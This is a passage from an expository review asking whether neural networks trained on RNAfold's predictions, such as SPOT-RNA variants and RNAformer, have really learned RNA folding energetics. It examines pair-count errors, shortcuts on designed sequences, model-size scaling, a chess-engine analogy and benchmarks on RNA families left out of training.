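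Some of the multibranch error may follow from the missing pairs. If a network leaves out a helix from a four-way loop, that helix's bases become unpaired bases in the loop, making it larger. If it leaves out a helix from a three-way loop, only two remain, and the loop counts as an internal loop. So a network that missed a fifth of all pairs would tend to predict too few multibranch loops and make them too large, even if it had no special difficulty with such loops.

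Agreement on such averages is weak evidence that a network has learned the model. If RNAfold's structures for 2,000 random strands were shuffled so that each went to the wrong strand, every average in the table would still match exactly, but almost every predicted pair would be wrong. Pair types are an especially easy test. *Minimal-AI* (2026), a talk on a small grammar-based model, reports that the pairing rules can be learned from sequences alone, without known structures.

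A stronger version of the check compares how often a network predicts each stack of two base pairs with that stack's measured energy. Grigorashvili, Chervontseva and Gelfand (2022), in *Predicting RNA secondary structure by a neural network*, trained a network called PredPair on natural structures and applied it to *E. coli* genes. The more stable a stack is in the measured energy tables, the more often PredPair predicted it (rank correlation −0.67). Grigorashvili and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to represent the stacking energies internally. But natural structures already contain more of the stable stacks, so a network that reproduced the stack frequencies in those structures would show much the same correlation without representing any energy.

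They also examined the network's internal activity. For each of twelve structures, they generated 100 random sequences with bases that could form the required pairs, then compared the network's average activity on them. Sequences made for the same structure did not cluster together. This negative result is not decisive either, because the sequences might have folded into other structures.

### More pairs than the strand has room for

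The networks failed most clearly on the number of pairs. Each base can have only one partner, so a strand of n bases has fewer than n/2 pairs. Flamm and colleagues folded 2,000 random strands at each of several lengths from 30 to 250 bases, and counted the pairs to which each network gave a probability above 0.5. RNAfold's count grew in proportion to the length, but the counts from all three network variants grew with the square of the length.

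Hofacker fitted curves to these counts that grow as about 0.31n for RNAfold and 0.0025n² for the network, where n is the sequence length. At 250 bases, RNAfold predicts about 74 pairs. The network's curve gives around 160, but 250 bases can form at most 125.

The curve has this shape because the network marked roughly 0.5% of the grid's approximately n²/2 possible pairs, whatever the strand's length. A network would do this if it scored each cell mostly by its surroundings. For example, a random 70-base strand has on average about four places where a helix of six pairs could form, and a 140-base strand has about 22. Based on nearby cells alone, these candidates look equally good in both strands. But the longer strand has room for only about twice as many pairs, so a larger share of its candidates must be rejected because they conflict with helices elsewhere. A network that doesn't account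 for these conflicts will accept too many candidates.

Training on a single length would produce the same error for a simpler reason. If every training strand has 70 bases, marking a fixed share of the cells fits the data as well as the correct rule, which is to mark a number proportional to the length. Most of the experiments used only 70-base strands, and these counts apparently did too. Repeating the count with the networks trained on mixed lengths would help separate the explanations, but Flamm and colleagues do not report doing so.

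The network's outputs also broke two rules that held for every training structure. Of 2,000 outputs for 100-base strands, 975 contained crossing pairs and 1,512 contained at least one base with more than one partner. In total, the outputs contained 2,407 crossing pairs and 6,250 cases of multiple pairing.

Such errors are possible because the network scores each cell separately. Illman, Szikszai and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable RNA Secondary Structure Extraction for Deep Learning*, explain that networks like SPOT-RNA end with a sigmoid, a function that turns each cell's raw score into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other cells. Nothing makes the probabilities for one base add up to at most 1. The loss is also a sum over separate cells, so it has no extra penalty for giving a base two partners. (It does penalise each wrong pair, and a network that always gave the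 right probabilities would never break the rule.)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to base 10 pairing with base 40, and 0.6 to base 10 pairing with base 62. At most one of these pairs can exist, so the two probabilities cannot both be right given the whole strand. Each could still be a reasonable estimate from part of the strand. Perhaps 60% of helices that look like each of these two really do form. Two partners above 0.5 therefore suggest that the network has not compared the rival helices with each other, as RNAfold does when it takes the minimum in its folding recurrence. The same reasoning applies to two pairs that cross, since RNAfold never returns both. The network may instead have been overconfident on 100-base strands because it had trained on shorter ones.

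Software can easily remove the illegal pairs afterwards. Flamm and colleagues did this for some of their results, but they doubted whether it would correct the underlying problem or only hide it. Their loop statistics presumably describe the cleaned-up structures and, if so, support this doubt. At 100 bases, these structures averaged about 22 pairs, against RNAfold's 27, so deleting the illegal pairs had not supplied the ones the network missed.

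Other output formats rule out some of the faults. PredPair predicts a single distribution over partners for each base, so a base's probabilities add up to 1. But it can still predict base 40 as the partner of base 10 and base 62 as the partner of base 40. Grigorashvili and colleagues found that such mismatches happened much more often with wrong pairs than with right ones.

Illman and colleagues enforce agreement in both directions by repeatedly rescaling the matrix during training until each row and column adds up to 1, counting the chance that a base stays unpaired. They also keep the matrix symmetric. The expected number of pairs in a sequence of n bases then cannot exceed n/2, and no base can have two partners with probabilities above 0.5, although pairs may still cross. Before any clean-up, the mean squared error of the rescaled outputs was about a quarter of that of an otherwise identical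 network that predicted each cell independently. This suggests that the constraint improves the predictions themselves rather than just hiding errors. However, Illman and colleagues deliberately trained and tested on the same RNA families, so their result doesn't show whether the constraint helps with unfamiliar structures.

### Designed and shuffled sequences

Flamm and colleagues also used random strands to reproduce one bias of the natural data without the others. They took the structures in bpRNA, the standard training collection, removed pseudoknots, and kept those of 25 to 120 bases. For each structure, they ran RNAinverse, a ViennaRNA program that searches for a sequence RNAfold will fold into that structure. If six runs found no exact match, they kept the best attempt and used the structure RNAfold predicted for it as the target.

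The result was 65,766 sequences that shared no ancestry but folded into the same few kinds of shape as the natural RNAs. The network trained briefly on random strands, then for 40 passes on 52,613 of the designed sequences. Flamm and colleagues then tested it on 10,000 further designed sequences and on shuffled versions of them. The shuffling preserved how often each base followed each other base but destroyed the design, so RNAfold predicted a much wider variety of structures for the shuffled strands.

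| Matthews correlation | Designed sequences | Shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|
| After the start on random strands | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| After training on designed sequences | 0.86 | 0.52 |

RNAfold supplied the correct answers for both test sets. A network that had learned RNAfold's energies and search should have scored about equally well on both, apart from any difference in how many near-ties the sets contain. The score of 0.86 therefore came largely from something specific to the designed sequences, and a researcher who tested only on those would not have discovered this. Removing similar sequences from the test set, a common precaution, would not have helped, because the designed sequences were already dissimilar.

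Flamm and colleagues conclude that the network does well on new sequences as long as the training data included their structures. In *RNA Structures*, a lecture three years later, Hofacker (2025) still presents the experiment and draws the same conclusion about deep networks in general.

The shuffled strands differ from the designed ones in two ways, so the experiment can't show which difference made the network fail on them. Their structures are unfamiliar, and nobody designed them to fold into anything. In a designed sequence, a long complementary stretch is probably there on purpose. A network could learn to predict pairing in such stretches without recognising any overall shape, and this would also fail on shuffled strands. The equal scores of 0.46 before the main training make it unlikely that shuffled strands are simply harder, but they don't rule out this second explanation. A third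 test set, designed to fold into structures that bpRNA lacks, would distinguish the two. If the network scored near 0.86 on it, the familiar shapes would not have been the cause. Under either explanation, the network had learned a shortcut that worked only on designed sequences.

### Whether later networks make the same errors

These results come from three variants of one design, and a better network might have avoided the errors. SPOT-RNA is mainly convolutional, and Hofacker attributes its errors to the bias of convolutional layers toward local features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with the recurrent block made the same error in the pair count. The training sets whose sizes are known were also small by later standards, at 30,000 to 80,000 strands. Franke and colleagues later trained RNAformer, which replaces most of the convolutions with attention, on 410,408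 sequences, and came much closer to RNAfold.

The clean-up step can also change accuracy a great deal. Illman and colleagues applied four procedures to the outputs of one small network with independent cells, and its average F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. RiNALMo, a much larger network, scored between 0.86 and 0.87 with all four. Flamm and colleagues' scores might therefore have risen somewhat with another procedure, but the raw pair count would have stayed the same.

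Nobody appears to have repeated the pair-count and loop checks on a later network trained on RNAfold's outputs. A few papers report related results on natural RNAs. *Kirigami* (2024) compares the energies of predicted and true structures and finds that three neural networks, including SPOT-RNA, get the typical energy per base about right. But the energy program cannot handle bases with several partners, one of the faults that Flamm and colleagues counted, so the comparison removes them first.

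*A divide-and-conquer approach based on deep learning for long RNA secondary structure* tests a network-based program called KnotFold on RNAs longer than 1,000 bases. KnotFold found 51% of the true pairs, but only 32% of its predictions were right, which implies that it predicted about 1.6 pairs for every true one. The old problem, if it persisted, would produce this kind of excess, but we can't tell from a single group of long RNAs how the excess grows with length.

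RNAformer's published precision and recall imply that its largest version predicts about 1% more pairs in total than RNAfold, and its smallest about 7% more. These totals don't rule out the faults seen in the 2022 network, because the test sequences average only 79 bases and none is longer than 182. The 2022 network's raw totals were also close to RNAfold's between 70 and 100 bases. RNAformer also scores each cell with a sigmoid, so its output format allows the same faults. Running it on random strands of increasing length and counting the pairs would be enough to show whether it has them.

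## Does accuracy that rises with model size show that the model was learned?

RNAformer came much closer to RNAfold than the 2022 networks had, and its largest version came closest. Because adding parameters improved the network without making it overfit, Franke and colleagues suggest that it may have learned how folding works and not merely memorised examples. But it could instead have learned rules of thumb that also work on new sequences, and a larger network could learn more of them.

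### The experiment

Franke and colleagues generated new sequences of up to 200 bases from Rfam, a database that sorts RNAs into families with common ancestry and a shared structure. They used each family's covariance model, a statistical description of its sequences and of the bases that pair in them, and then folded all the new sequences with RNAfold. The 410,408 training sequences came from 3,796 families and the 3,344 test sequences from another 30, so the network could not score well by copying from close relatives.

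RNAformer's layers suit the folding recurrence fairly well. To compute W(i, j), the recurrence adds W(i, k) and W(k+1, j) for each split point k. If the network stored these values in its grid, the first would be in row i and the second in column j, and the attention layers give cell (i, j) access to exactly that row and column. For a stack, the recurrence uses V(i+1, j−1), which would be in the diagonally adjacent cell, within the convolutional layer's range.

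Row and column attention do not match the recurrence exactly. The recurrence adds the two numbers for the same k before taking the minimum, whereas row attention and column attention each compute a separate weighted average. The same attention layers also suit simpler methods. For example, all possible partners of base i lie in row i, so a network could use row attention only to favour the partner that looks strongest.

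Franke and colleagues varied the network's size by changing its width, the number of values that each cell holds. Widths of 64, 128 and 256 gave about 2, 8 and 32 million parameters. Every version had six blocks. Another version, also with 32 million parameters, ran the same six blocks repeatedly, adding the result of each pass to the original grid before the next pass. This *recycling* adds computation but no parameters.

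| Network | F1 | Solved fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters | 0.846 | 22.9% |
| 8 million | 0.919 | 49.7% |
| 32 million | 0.948 | 68.1% |
| 32 million, with recycling | 0.967 | 83.5% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. Franke and colleagues give F1 scores of 94.8 ± 0.026 and 96.7 ± 0.017 for the two largest versions. The spreads are negligible if they are in percentage points, but about as large as the difference between the two versions if they are fractions, like the scores in the table.

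The only other entry in the published table is RNAfold, which scores 1 by definition. A program that follows a crude rule, such as "keep adding the longest helix that still fits", would have been a useful comparison. Without one, it is hard to judge how much a network must learn to score 0.846.

### How the figures and claims changed

An earlier paper by Franke, Runge and Hutter (2023), *Scalable Deep Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*, describes the same experiment, with the same numbers of training and test sequences but different results. The solved fractions in its table are 37.2%, 60.0%, 65.2% and 84.5%. For the largest network, the table lists an F1 of 0.967 and a solved fraction of 84.5%, but the paper's text gives 94.8 and 76.3%.

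The best result hardly changed between the two papers, but the gain from model size did. In 2023, going from 8 to 32 million parameters added about 5 percentage points to the solved fraction. In 2024, the same increase added 18 points, mainly because the 8-million-parameter network's solved fraction was 14 points lower than in 2023. Something other than size caused that drop, possibly the different training settings the papers list, so exactly how the solved fraction rises with size in either paper deserves little weight.

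The claims changed less. Franke and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their result "suggests" that RNAformer can learn the underlying biophysical model, and in 2024 that it "indicates" this. A reworded abstract that they distribute with their software extends the claim to learning such a model "across RNA families". *Synthetic RNA Evolution Enables Accurate Alignment-Free 3D Structure Prediction* (Franke, Tennie and colleagues, 2026), the most recent description of the network, still lists the training settings for a "biophysical model" but reports no result for it and makes no claim about it. That paper is about three-dimensional structure, so the omission need not mean that Franke and colleagues have changed their minds.

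### Fewer failures, but no better ones

The table also contains some information about the sequences that each network got wrong. A solved sequence has an F1 of 1. If a share s of the sequences is solved and the average F1 is F, the unsolved sequences must have an average of

$$u = \frac{F - s}{1 - s}.$$

For the smallest network this is (0.846 − 0.229)/(1 − 0.229) = 0.617/0.771 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.84, 0.84 and 0.80 for the other three. The 2023 table gives values between 0.79 and 0.82.

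This calculation assumes that F1 is averaged over sequences, not computed from all base pairs pooled together. Franke and colleagues do not state which they used, but their other figures suggest an average. A pooled F1 would equal the harmonic mean of their reported precision and recall, which is 0.849 for the smallest network and 0.921 for the next. The published F1 scores are slightly lower, at 0.846 and 0.919, which is consistent with averaging over sequences because averaging can only lower the score.

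So a larger network failed on fewer sequences, but its failures were about as bad as a small network's. The hard sequences may still have improved, because the sequences that a larger network gets wrong are harder on average. Suppose the smallest network scored 0.65 on the 16.5% of sequences that the best one still gets wrong. The smallest network's other failures would then average 0.84, and the hard sequences would have improved from 0.65 to 0.80. Even then, about four-fifths of the overall rise in F1 would come from sequences that became exactly right.

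A score of 0.80 also rules out the possibility that the network makes only occasional, independent mistakes on single pairs. RNAfold probably predicts about 20 pairs on a typical test sequence. For 83.5% of such structures to be perfect, each pair would need about a 99.1% chance of being right. A failed structure would then usually have one wrong pair and score at least 0.94. The real failures are much worse. Either a typical failure has a whole helix missing or misplaced, or the average combines many small mistakes with some completely wrong folds.

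A network that runs the recurrence with slightly imprecise energies could make such errors when structures have nearly equal energies, and one that never compares complete structures could make them even when the energies are far apart.

### What width and repetition could add

If RNAformer had learned the nearest-neighbour model in a compact form, one might expect a small network to be enough. The smallest RNAformer has 150 times as many parameters as the energy model, which has about 13,000, yet it solved less than a quarter of the sequences. This counts against the idea that the networks store an energy table and apply a general procedure to it, but only weakly, because training may fail to find a compact solution that exists, and a narrow cell may lack room for all the partial results that the recurrence needs.

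Accuracy also rises with size when there is no solver to learn from. Franke and colleagues trained the same design on natural structures and tested it on TS0, a standard benchmark whose RNAs belong to many of the same families as the training data. The F1 score rose with size from 0.669 to 0.702 to 0.714, and reached 0.725 with recycling. RNAfold scores only 0.492 on TS0, according to the 2023 paper, so the networks must have been learning something other than RNAfold's model.

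The larger networks may also have become better at using a peculiarity of the Rfam sequences. A covariance model tends to preserve the family's base pairs when it generates a sequence, so in both the training and test families, a long complementary stretch usually pairs in the family's structure. The designed sequences of Flamm and colleagues had the same property, and their network did far worse on shuffled versions. Franke and colleagues do not report a test on shuffled sequences.

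Recycling is more interesting than width because it improved the results without increasing the network's capacity to store patterns. It cut the share of failed sequences by almost half, from 31.9% to 16.5%, while going from 8 to 32 million parameters had cut it by only 37%. Repeated passes help if the answer has to be computed in successive steps, as in the folding recurrence, where long intervals depend on shorter ones.

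Recycling also helped much less on natural structures, raising the solved fraction on TS0 only from 14% to 17%. This fits the idea that copying RNAfold takes more step-by-step computation than recognising natural folds does, although flaws in the natural data may limit any network's score on TS0.

But other procedures besides dynamic programming also need several steps. A network could start with every plausible helix and, on each pass, weaken the ones that conflict with stronger neighbours. After a few passes, a consistent structure would remain. This method would improve with repetition and would often find RNAfold's answer, but it would fail where a strong helix blocks two weaker ones whose combined energy is lower than its own. The recycled network was also trained with the repeated passes, so some of the gain may come from the difference in training.

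An easy follow-up would be to take one trained network and vary only the number of passes. If the network builds structures from short intervals to long ones, it should predict hairpins correctly after the first pass or two and need more passes for pairs between distant bases. If it instead resolves conflicts between rival helices, the number of passes it needs should depend more on how many rival helices a strand has than on the distance between paired bases.

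### A student that scores above its teacher

Franke and colleagues also tested the 2023 networks on TS-hard, a set of 28 natural RNAs with experimentally determined structures. The networks had learned only from RNAfold's predictions, and the researchers had removed sequences related to TS-hard from the training data.

| Network | Agreement with RNAfold (F1) | Accuracy on TS-hard (F1) |
|---|---|---|
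| 2 million parameters | 0.870 | 0.625 |
| 8 million | 0.925 | 0.639 |
| 32 million | 0.936 | 0.642 |
| 32 million, with recycling | 0.967 | 0.651 |
| RNAfold | 1 | 0.636 |

Franke and colleagues read these scores as further support, because they rise with model size and come close to RNAfold's. But a perfect copy of RNAfold would score exactly 0.636. From 8 million parameters on, each improvement moved the networks' scores further from that number, while their agreement with RNAfold on the other test set kept rising. A network that scores higher than RNAfold must differ from it on some predictions, so the higher score is evidence against a perfect copy.

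The best network's average lead of 0.015 over RNAfold is weak evidence, because the set has only 28 sequences. The lead adds up to 0.42 across the set, so a single RNA on which RNAfold scores 0.3 and the network 0.72 could account for all of it. If the network chose differently from RNAfold only when two structures were nearly tied, some of its choices would be right by luck.

A student can also be systematically more accurate than its teacher, by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. Suppose many training sequences contain similar hairpins, and RNAfold predicts most of them correctly but misses a few because one value in its energy table is slightly off. Training on all these examples pushes the student towards the majority answer. The student may then correctly predict hairpins that RNAfold misses, because it has not learned RNAfold's exact energies.

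A predictor can also score near 0.636 without using RNAfold's model. In the 2026 comparison by Franke and colleagues, CONTRAfold, which uses learned scores instead of measured energies, scores 0.625 on TS-hard, the same as the smallest student. An RNAformer trained on natural structures scores 0.601 before a final round of training on experimental structures and 0.679 after it.

In 2023, Franke and colleagues wrote that this result needed further investigation and "a closer look at what the RNAformer layers models in detail". Only after that would they speculate about whether the lead came from the network's design or from slight deviations from the biophysical model it had learned. Their wording presupposes that the network had learned the biophysical model, which examining the layers could also have tested. Neither of the later papers reports examining them.

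### The same experiment with a chess engine

Ruoss and colleagues tested imitation on a much larger scale. They took 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers (networks built from attention layers) of three sizes to predict these evaluations without searching through possible continuations.

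| Player | Layers | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 88.9% | 2025 |
| 136 million | 8 | 94.5% | 2259 |
| 270 million | 16 | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, as used for training | – | 99.8% | 2711 |

The ratings come from games between the programs. A gap of 412 rating points means that the largest student would be expected to score about 9% in a match against its teacher. On the puzzles the gap is only 4.4 percentage points, but the student fails 4.6% of them and Stockfish fails 0.2%.

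More training data also helped at every network size. Networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games, but not on 100,000. Franke and colleagues varied only the size of their network, although they could have generated as many training examples as they wanted with RNAfold.

Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation and conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether more scaling would close the remaining gap.

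The paper's own comparisons give reasons to doubt the first conclusion. Leela Chess Zero is another chess engine, whose network was trained on games that the engine played against itself. With its search switched off, so that it evaluates only the positions one move ahead, it solves 95.9% of the puzzles and has a tournament rating of 2418, both slightly higher than the figures for the best network trained on Stockfish's outputs. The comparison is rough, because Leela's network also receives the earlier moves of the game as input and was trained very differently. Still, it shows that a network can reach this level without learning from Stockfish's outputs.

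Stockfish searches through possible continuations and uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. A student could match many of Stockfish's answers without searching if it learned a much better evaluation. The corresponding student in RNA folding would learn good energies, or something even more informative, without really minimising energy.

If the students carry out some search from layer to layer, extra layers should help. The evidence is mixed. The step from 136 to 270 million parameters doubled the number of layers at the same width and added 40 rating points, with an uncertainty of about 15 on each rating. In a separate test, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The networks solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Eight layers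 were much better than two or four, but adding more made little difference. The dip at four layers suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

Giving Stockfish more time per move made no clear difference either. Small students trained on its evaluations solved 84.0% of the puzzles when it had 0.05 seconds per move and 83.3% when it had 0.5 seconds. A student that reproduced Stockfish's search might have improved when that search went deeper. These students seem to have been limited by what they could compute, not by the quality of the evaluations they learned from.

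Another chess result is directly relevant to RNAformer. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on 40 million examples each. One learned the value of each move, one the value of each position, and one only which move Stockfish considered best. The third was rated about 250 points below the other two. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone carries less information than the values. RNAfold's structures are the same kind of target, because each gives only the solver's best answer. Folding networks trained on pair probabilities might therefore come closer to RNAfold at every size, and a curve of accuracy against size based on structures alone may understate what these networks can learn.

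### Curves that would separate the explanations

These explanations all predict that accuracy will rise with model size, so a single accuracy figure for each size cannot distinguish between them. Splitting the errors at each size by energy gap, length and loop type would be more informative.

The energy gap is the difference in energy between RNAfold's structure and the next-best one. Suppose a network effectively runs the recurrence, but with random errors in its energies. If its error in the gap is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it will choose the wrong structure with the following probability.

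| Energy gap (kcal/mol) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 kcal/mol | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| σ = 0.5 kcal/mol | 50% | 16% | 2% | 0.003% |

On this hypothesis, a larger network has a smaller σ, so its errors are concentrated at smaller gaps. The curves for all sizes have the same shape once each network's gaps are divided by its own σ. Real strands have more than two competing structures, so the numbers would differ, but errors at large gaps should still be rare. A network that relies on rules of thumb would make errors wherever its rules failed, even at gaps of 2 or 4 kcal/mol. A larger network of this kind would make fewer of these errors, but they would not be confined to near-ties.

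Plotting errors against length would test whether the network has enough successive steps. If a network builds up intervals but runs out of steps, its accuracy should drop sharply beyond a certain length. Recycling should move that drop to longer strands, while extra width should have little effect. A network with imprecise energies should get worse only gradually, because longer strands have more competing structures with similar energies. The Rfam test sequences are too short for this test to work well. Random strands of fixed lengths would be better, and RNAfold could supply as many as needed.

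The comparison between loop types has to use equal energy gaps, because structures with multibranch loops may have competitors closer in energy. If the network applies one general procedure, it should handle a multibranch loop nearly as well as a hairpin at the same gap, apart from errors in particular energy terms. If it has learned a collection of separate patterns, small networks should predict only the common loops correctly, and large networks should also predict the rare ones. Adding training examples of a rare loop should then improve accuracy on that loop and little else.

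In their supplement, Franke and colleagues report that the best network found 97.4% of RNAfold's G–C and A–U pairs and 89.8% of its G–U pairs. These figures are hard to use because they don't match the overall result. About 12% of the pairs are G–U, so the network should have found roughly 96.5% of all pairs, but the same table gives 97.3%. Sequences without any G–U pairs were probably counted as zeros in the G–U average. If so, the real difference between the types is only about one percentage point.

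The trained weights of a 32-million-parameter network from this experiment are public, so anyone could plot its errors against energy gap, length and loop type without training anything. To see how the curves change with size, they would need to retrain only the smaller networks.

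## Testing on RNA families left out of training

Franke and colleagues tested RNAformer's imitation of RNAfold only on RNA families left out of its training. RNA researchers adopted this precaution because a network trained on natural structures can score highly by recognising which family a sequence belongs to. The precaution works well against that shortcut, but it removes fewer shortcuts when the training structures come from RNAfold.

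### How relatives make a test too easy

As members of an RNA family diverge, evolution preserves their structure more than their sequence. If a mutation breaks a G–C pair, further mutations can replace it with an A–U pair, which preserves the fold. *Deep learning models for RNA secondary structure prediction (probably) do not generalize* (Szikszai, Wise and colleagues, 2022) shows three transfer RNAs (tRNAs) that share fewer than 60% of their bases but fold almost identically.

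A network trained on many tRNAs can therefore recognise a new one from a few typical bases and predict the cloverleaf shape that tRNAs share, without comparing any energies. Networks recognise families easily. *RiNALMo* (Penić, Vlašić and colleagues, 2024) describes an RNA *language model*, a network trained on sequences alone to fill in hidden bases. Its internal representations of RNAs from nine families formed mostly separate clusters, one for each family.

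The usual precaution was to remove any training sequence that shared more than 80% of its bases with a test sequence. Two sequences with the same structure can still end up on opposite sides of the split. A typical tRNA has 77 bases and about 21 pairs. Replacing both bases in eight of those pairs changes 16 bases and lowers the identity to 79%, but every pair stays in the same place.

SPOT-RNA's developers added a search with BLAST, a program that finds similar stretches of sequence, and removed even weak matches. But BLAST also compares only bases, so it misses relatives whose sequences have diverged greatly. On the developers' test set, SPOT-RNA had an F1 score of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for RNAfold. On a later set of new families, SPOT-RNA scored 0.60 and RNAfold 0.62.

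### Stricter ways to split the data

In *family-fold cross-validation*, researchers train the network on all families but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every family. Some families are related, and Rfam groups these into clans. For example, tRNA shares a clan with tmRNA, a longer molecule with a tRNA-like part, so training on tmRNAs exposes a network to something like a tRNA. In 2022, Szikszai and colleagues recommended putting all the families in a clan in either the training set or the test set.

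Many sequences have no family label. Researchers can instead check how well such sequences fit the covariance model of a test family. Franke and colleagues did this for their tests on natural RNAs in four steps:

1. They searched a large sequence database for relatives of each RNA in the TS-hard test set.
2. They aligned the relatives, taking both sequence and likely structure into account.
3. They built a covariance model from each alignment.
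4. They removed every training sequence that matched a model with an E-value of 0.1 or less. (The E-value is the number of equally good matches that a search would find by chance.)

The split for the RNAfold experiment was simpler, because Franke and colleagues had generated each sequence from a known family's model. They chose the 30 test families at random and do not mention clans, so some test families may be closely related to some of the 3,796 training families.

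Researchers can also compare the structures themselves, for example by using the tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one structure into another. Szikszai and colleagues applied it to the training and test sets of an earlier network, DMfold. On average, the nearest training structure was 14 changes away from a test structure. In their own data, where whole families were left out of training, the average was 135.

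### Natural structures: the 2022 result

To show how much the split matters, Szikszai and colleagues built a deliberately simple network and tested it on 3,865 natural RNAs from nine families. The network predicted which bases were paired. RNAstructure, a classical program with nearly the same energy model as RNAfold, then used these predictions to adjust its energies before folding the strand. Szikszai and colleagues also retrained two published networks, MXfold2 and UFold, leaving out each family in turn.

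| Mean F1 over nine families | Random split | Family left out |
|---|---|---|
| RNAstructure alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RNAstructure with the simple network | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MXfold2 | – | 0.51 |
| UFold | – | 0.44 |

The simple network's score on 5S ribosomal RNA fell from 0.94 to 0.46 when that family was left out of training. For each of the nine families, predictions from a network trained without that family made RNAstructure worse, even though the program still had its measured energies and its search. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, because accuracy on the 5S family was poor throughout training.

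The test was harsh, as Szikszai and colleagues acknowledge, because eight families are very few from which to learn how RNA folds in general. But Qiu (2023) found the same weakness in *Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models* by varying how similar the training and test sequences were. The performance gap between seen and unseen RNAs widened quickly as similarity fell, and the models with the best scores tended to generalise worst.

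### Natural structures: the 2026 benchmark

In *Deep learning for RNA secondary structure determination*, Szikszai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested published networks on RNAs outside every known family. They started with 1,167 experimentally determined structures that had no match in Rfam, even at a permissive E-value of 1.0. Nearly all training data come from Rfam families, so most of these RNAs should be new to any network. After removing RNAs with little secondary structure and checking the rest by hand, they kept 89 structures in 47 groups. Eighteen of the groups are aptamers, which are short RNAs that bind a particular molecule.

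They averaged the scores within each group so that a group with many similar structures would not dominate. They also excluded structures that overlapped with the networks' known training data.

| Method | How it predicts a structure | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EternaFold | dynamic programming with parameters fitted to data | 0.758 |
| MXfold2 | dynamic programming with measured energies and a network's scores | 0.742 |
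| RNA-FM | language model with a network that scores pairs | 0.710 |
| SPOT-RNA | network that scores pairs | 0.702 |
| RiNALMo | language model with a network that scores pairs | 0.544 |

The averages for RNAstructure and ViennaRNA lie between those of RNA-FM and MXfold2. Neither of the top two methods, EternaFold and MXfold2, was significantly better than these classical programs in paired t-tests. For EternaFold, the P values were 0.592 against RNAstructure and 0.475 against ViennaRNA. For MXfold2, they were 0.959 and 0.800. Only RiNALMo differed significantly, and it did worse than every other method.

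These tests do not show that the other methods are equally accurate. If the difference between two methods varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 0.2, testing on 47 groups gives the average difference only to within about 0.06. EternaFold's small lead also calls for caution because its training data include many synthetic RNAs that may resemble the aptamers.

SPOT-RNA's training data included 29 of the 89 structures. It scored 0.743 on all 89 and 0.702 without those 29. The overlap may explain the difference, although the excluded structures may also have been easier.

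The two highest-scoring methods use dynamic programming, so neither had to learn the search. MXfold2 also keeps the measured energies. These built-in parts probably help with new families, but MXfold2 still did poorly on them in 2022, when it had been trained on only eight families. The version in the 2026 benchmark had been trained on a much more varied collection.

### RiNALMo's success on unseen families

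RiNALMo's low score is surprising, because Penić and colleagues had reported that it generalises well to unseen families. They first trained its 650 million parameters on 36 million unlabelled RNA sequences, then trained it to predict structures using the nine splits from the 2022 study. Its mean F1 on the left-out families was 0.72, against 0.59 for RNAstructure. It did better than RNAstructure on eight of the nine families, but scored only 0.12 on the ninth, telomerase RNA, a failure they could not explain.

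In *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction*, Zablocki, Bugnon and colleagues (2025) tested RiNALMo independently. They left its language model unchanged and trained a small network to predict base pairs from its representations. They compared the results with those of LinearPartition-V, a classical program based on measured energies.

| Test set | RiNALMo, median F1 | LinearPartition-V, median F1 |
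|---|---|---|
| Random split of the nine families | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 80% identity cutoff | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| New Rfam families | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Zablocki and colleagues also repeated the test with each of the nine families left out of training in turn, and partly confirmed the original claim. RiNALMo did well on some of the missing families, such as tmRNA, where it scored 0.73 and the classical program scored 0.42, but it did badly on others.

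The unlabelled sequences may explain the difference. Penić and colleagues removed a family's structures from the second stage of training, but the first stage used general RNA databases, which contain many members of the same families. When training hides one base of a pair in a tRNA, the other base helps predict it, so a network trained on thousands of tRNAs can learn which positions change together, and therefore which ones pair. This would help most with large, well-studied families such as the nine in the 2022 study, less with small new families, and hardly at all with the RNAs in the 2026 benchmark. The explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested it by removing a family from both stages, and it does not account for the telomerase result.

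Later accounts disagree about whether RiNALMo generalises to families absent from training. *From rules to foundation models*, a 2026 review of RNA design for gene silencing, repeats the claim that it does. Sacco and colleagues stress the drop that Zablocki and colleagues found. Illman and colleagues write that no existing deep network has been shown to generalise sufficiently without strong thermodynamic constraints. ERNIE-RNA, a language model with a built-in bias towards bases that can pair, is a partial exception. It matched the classical program's 0.67 on the new Rfam families. But when Zablocki and colleagues trained it on only 150 experimental structures and tested it on 62 others, its median fell below 0.40, while the classical program again scored 0.67.

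### The same split with RNAfold's answers

RNAfold applies the same energies and the same search to every strand, with no special rule for families such as tRNA. It may fold two members of a family differently, because changing a single base can alter the minimum free energy structure. A sequence's family is therefore a weaker clue to RNAfold's output than to the natural structure. As a result, a network trained on RNAfold's outputs loses less accuracy on families left out of training than one trained on natural structures.

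Anyone could measure how much recognising a family helps to predict RNAfold's output. For each family, they could take the structure that RNAfold returns most often, align it to the other members and count how many of the pairs RNAfold predicts for those members it contains. If it contains few of them, recognising the family would not have helped much, and a good score on new families would be correspondingly less impressive.

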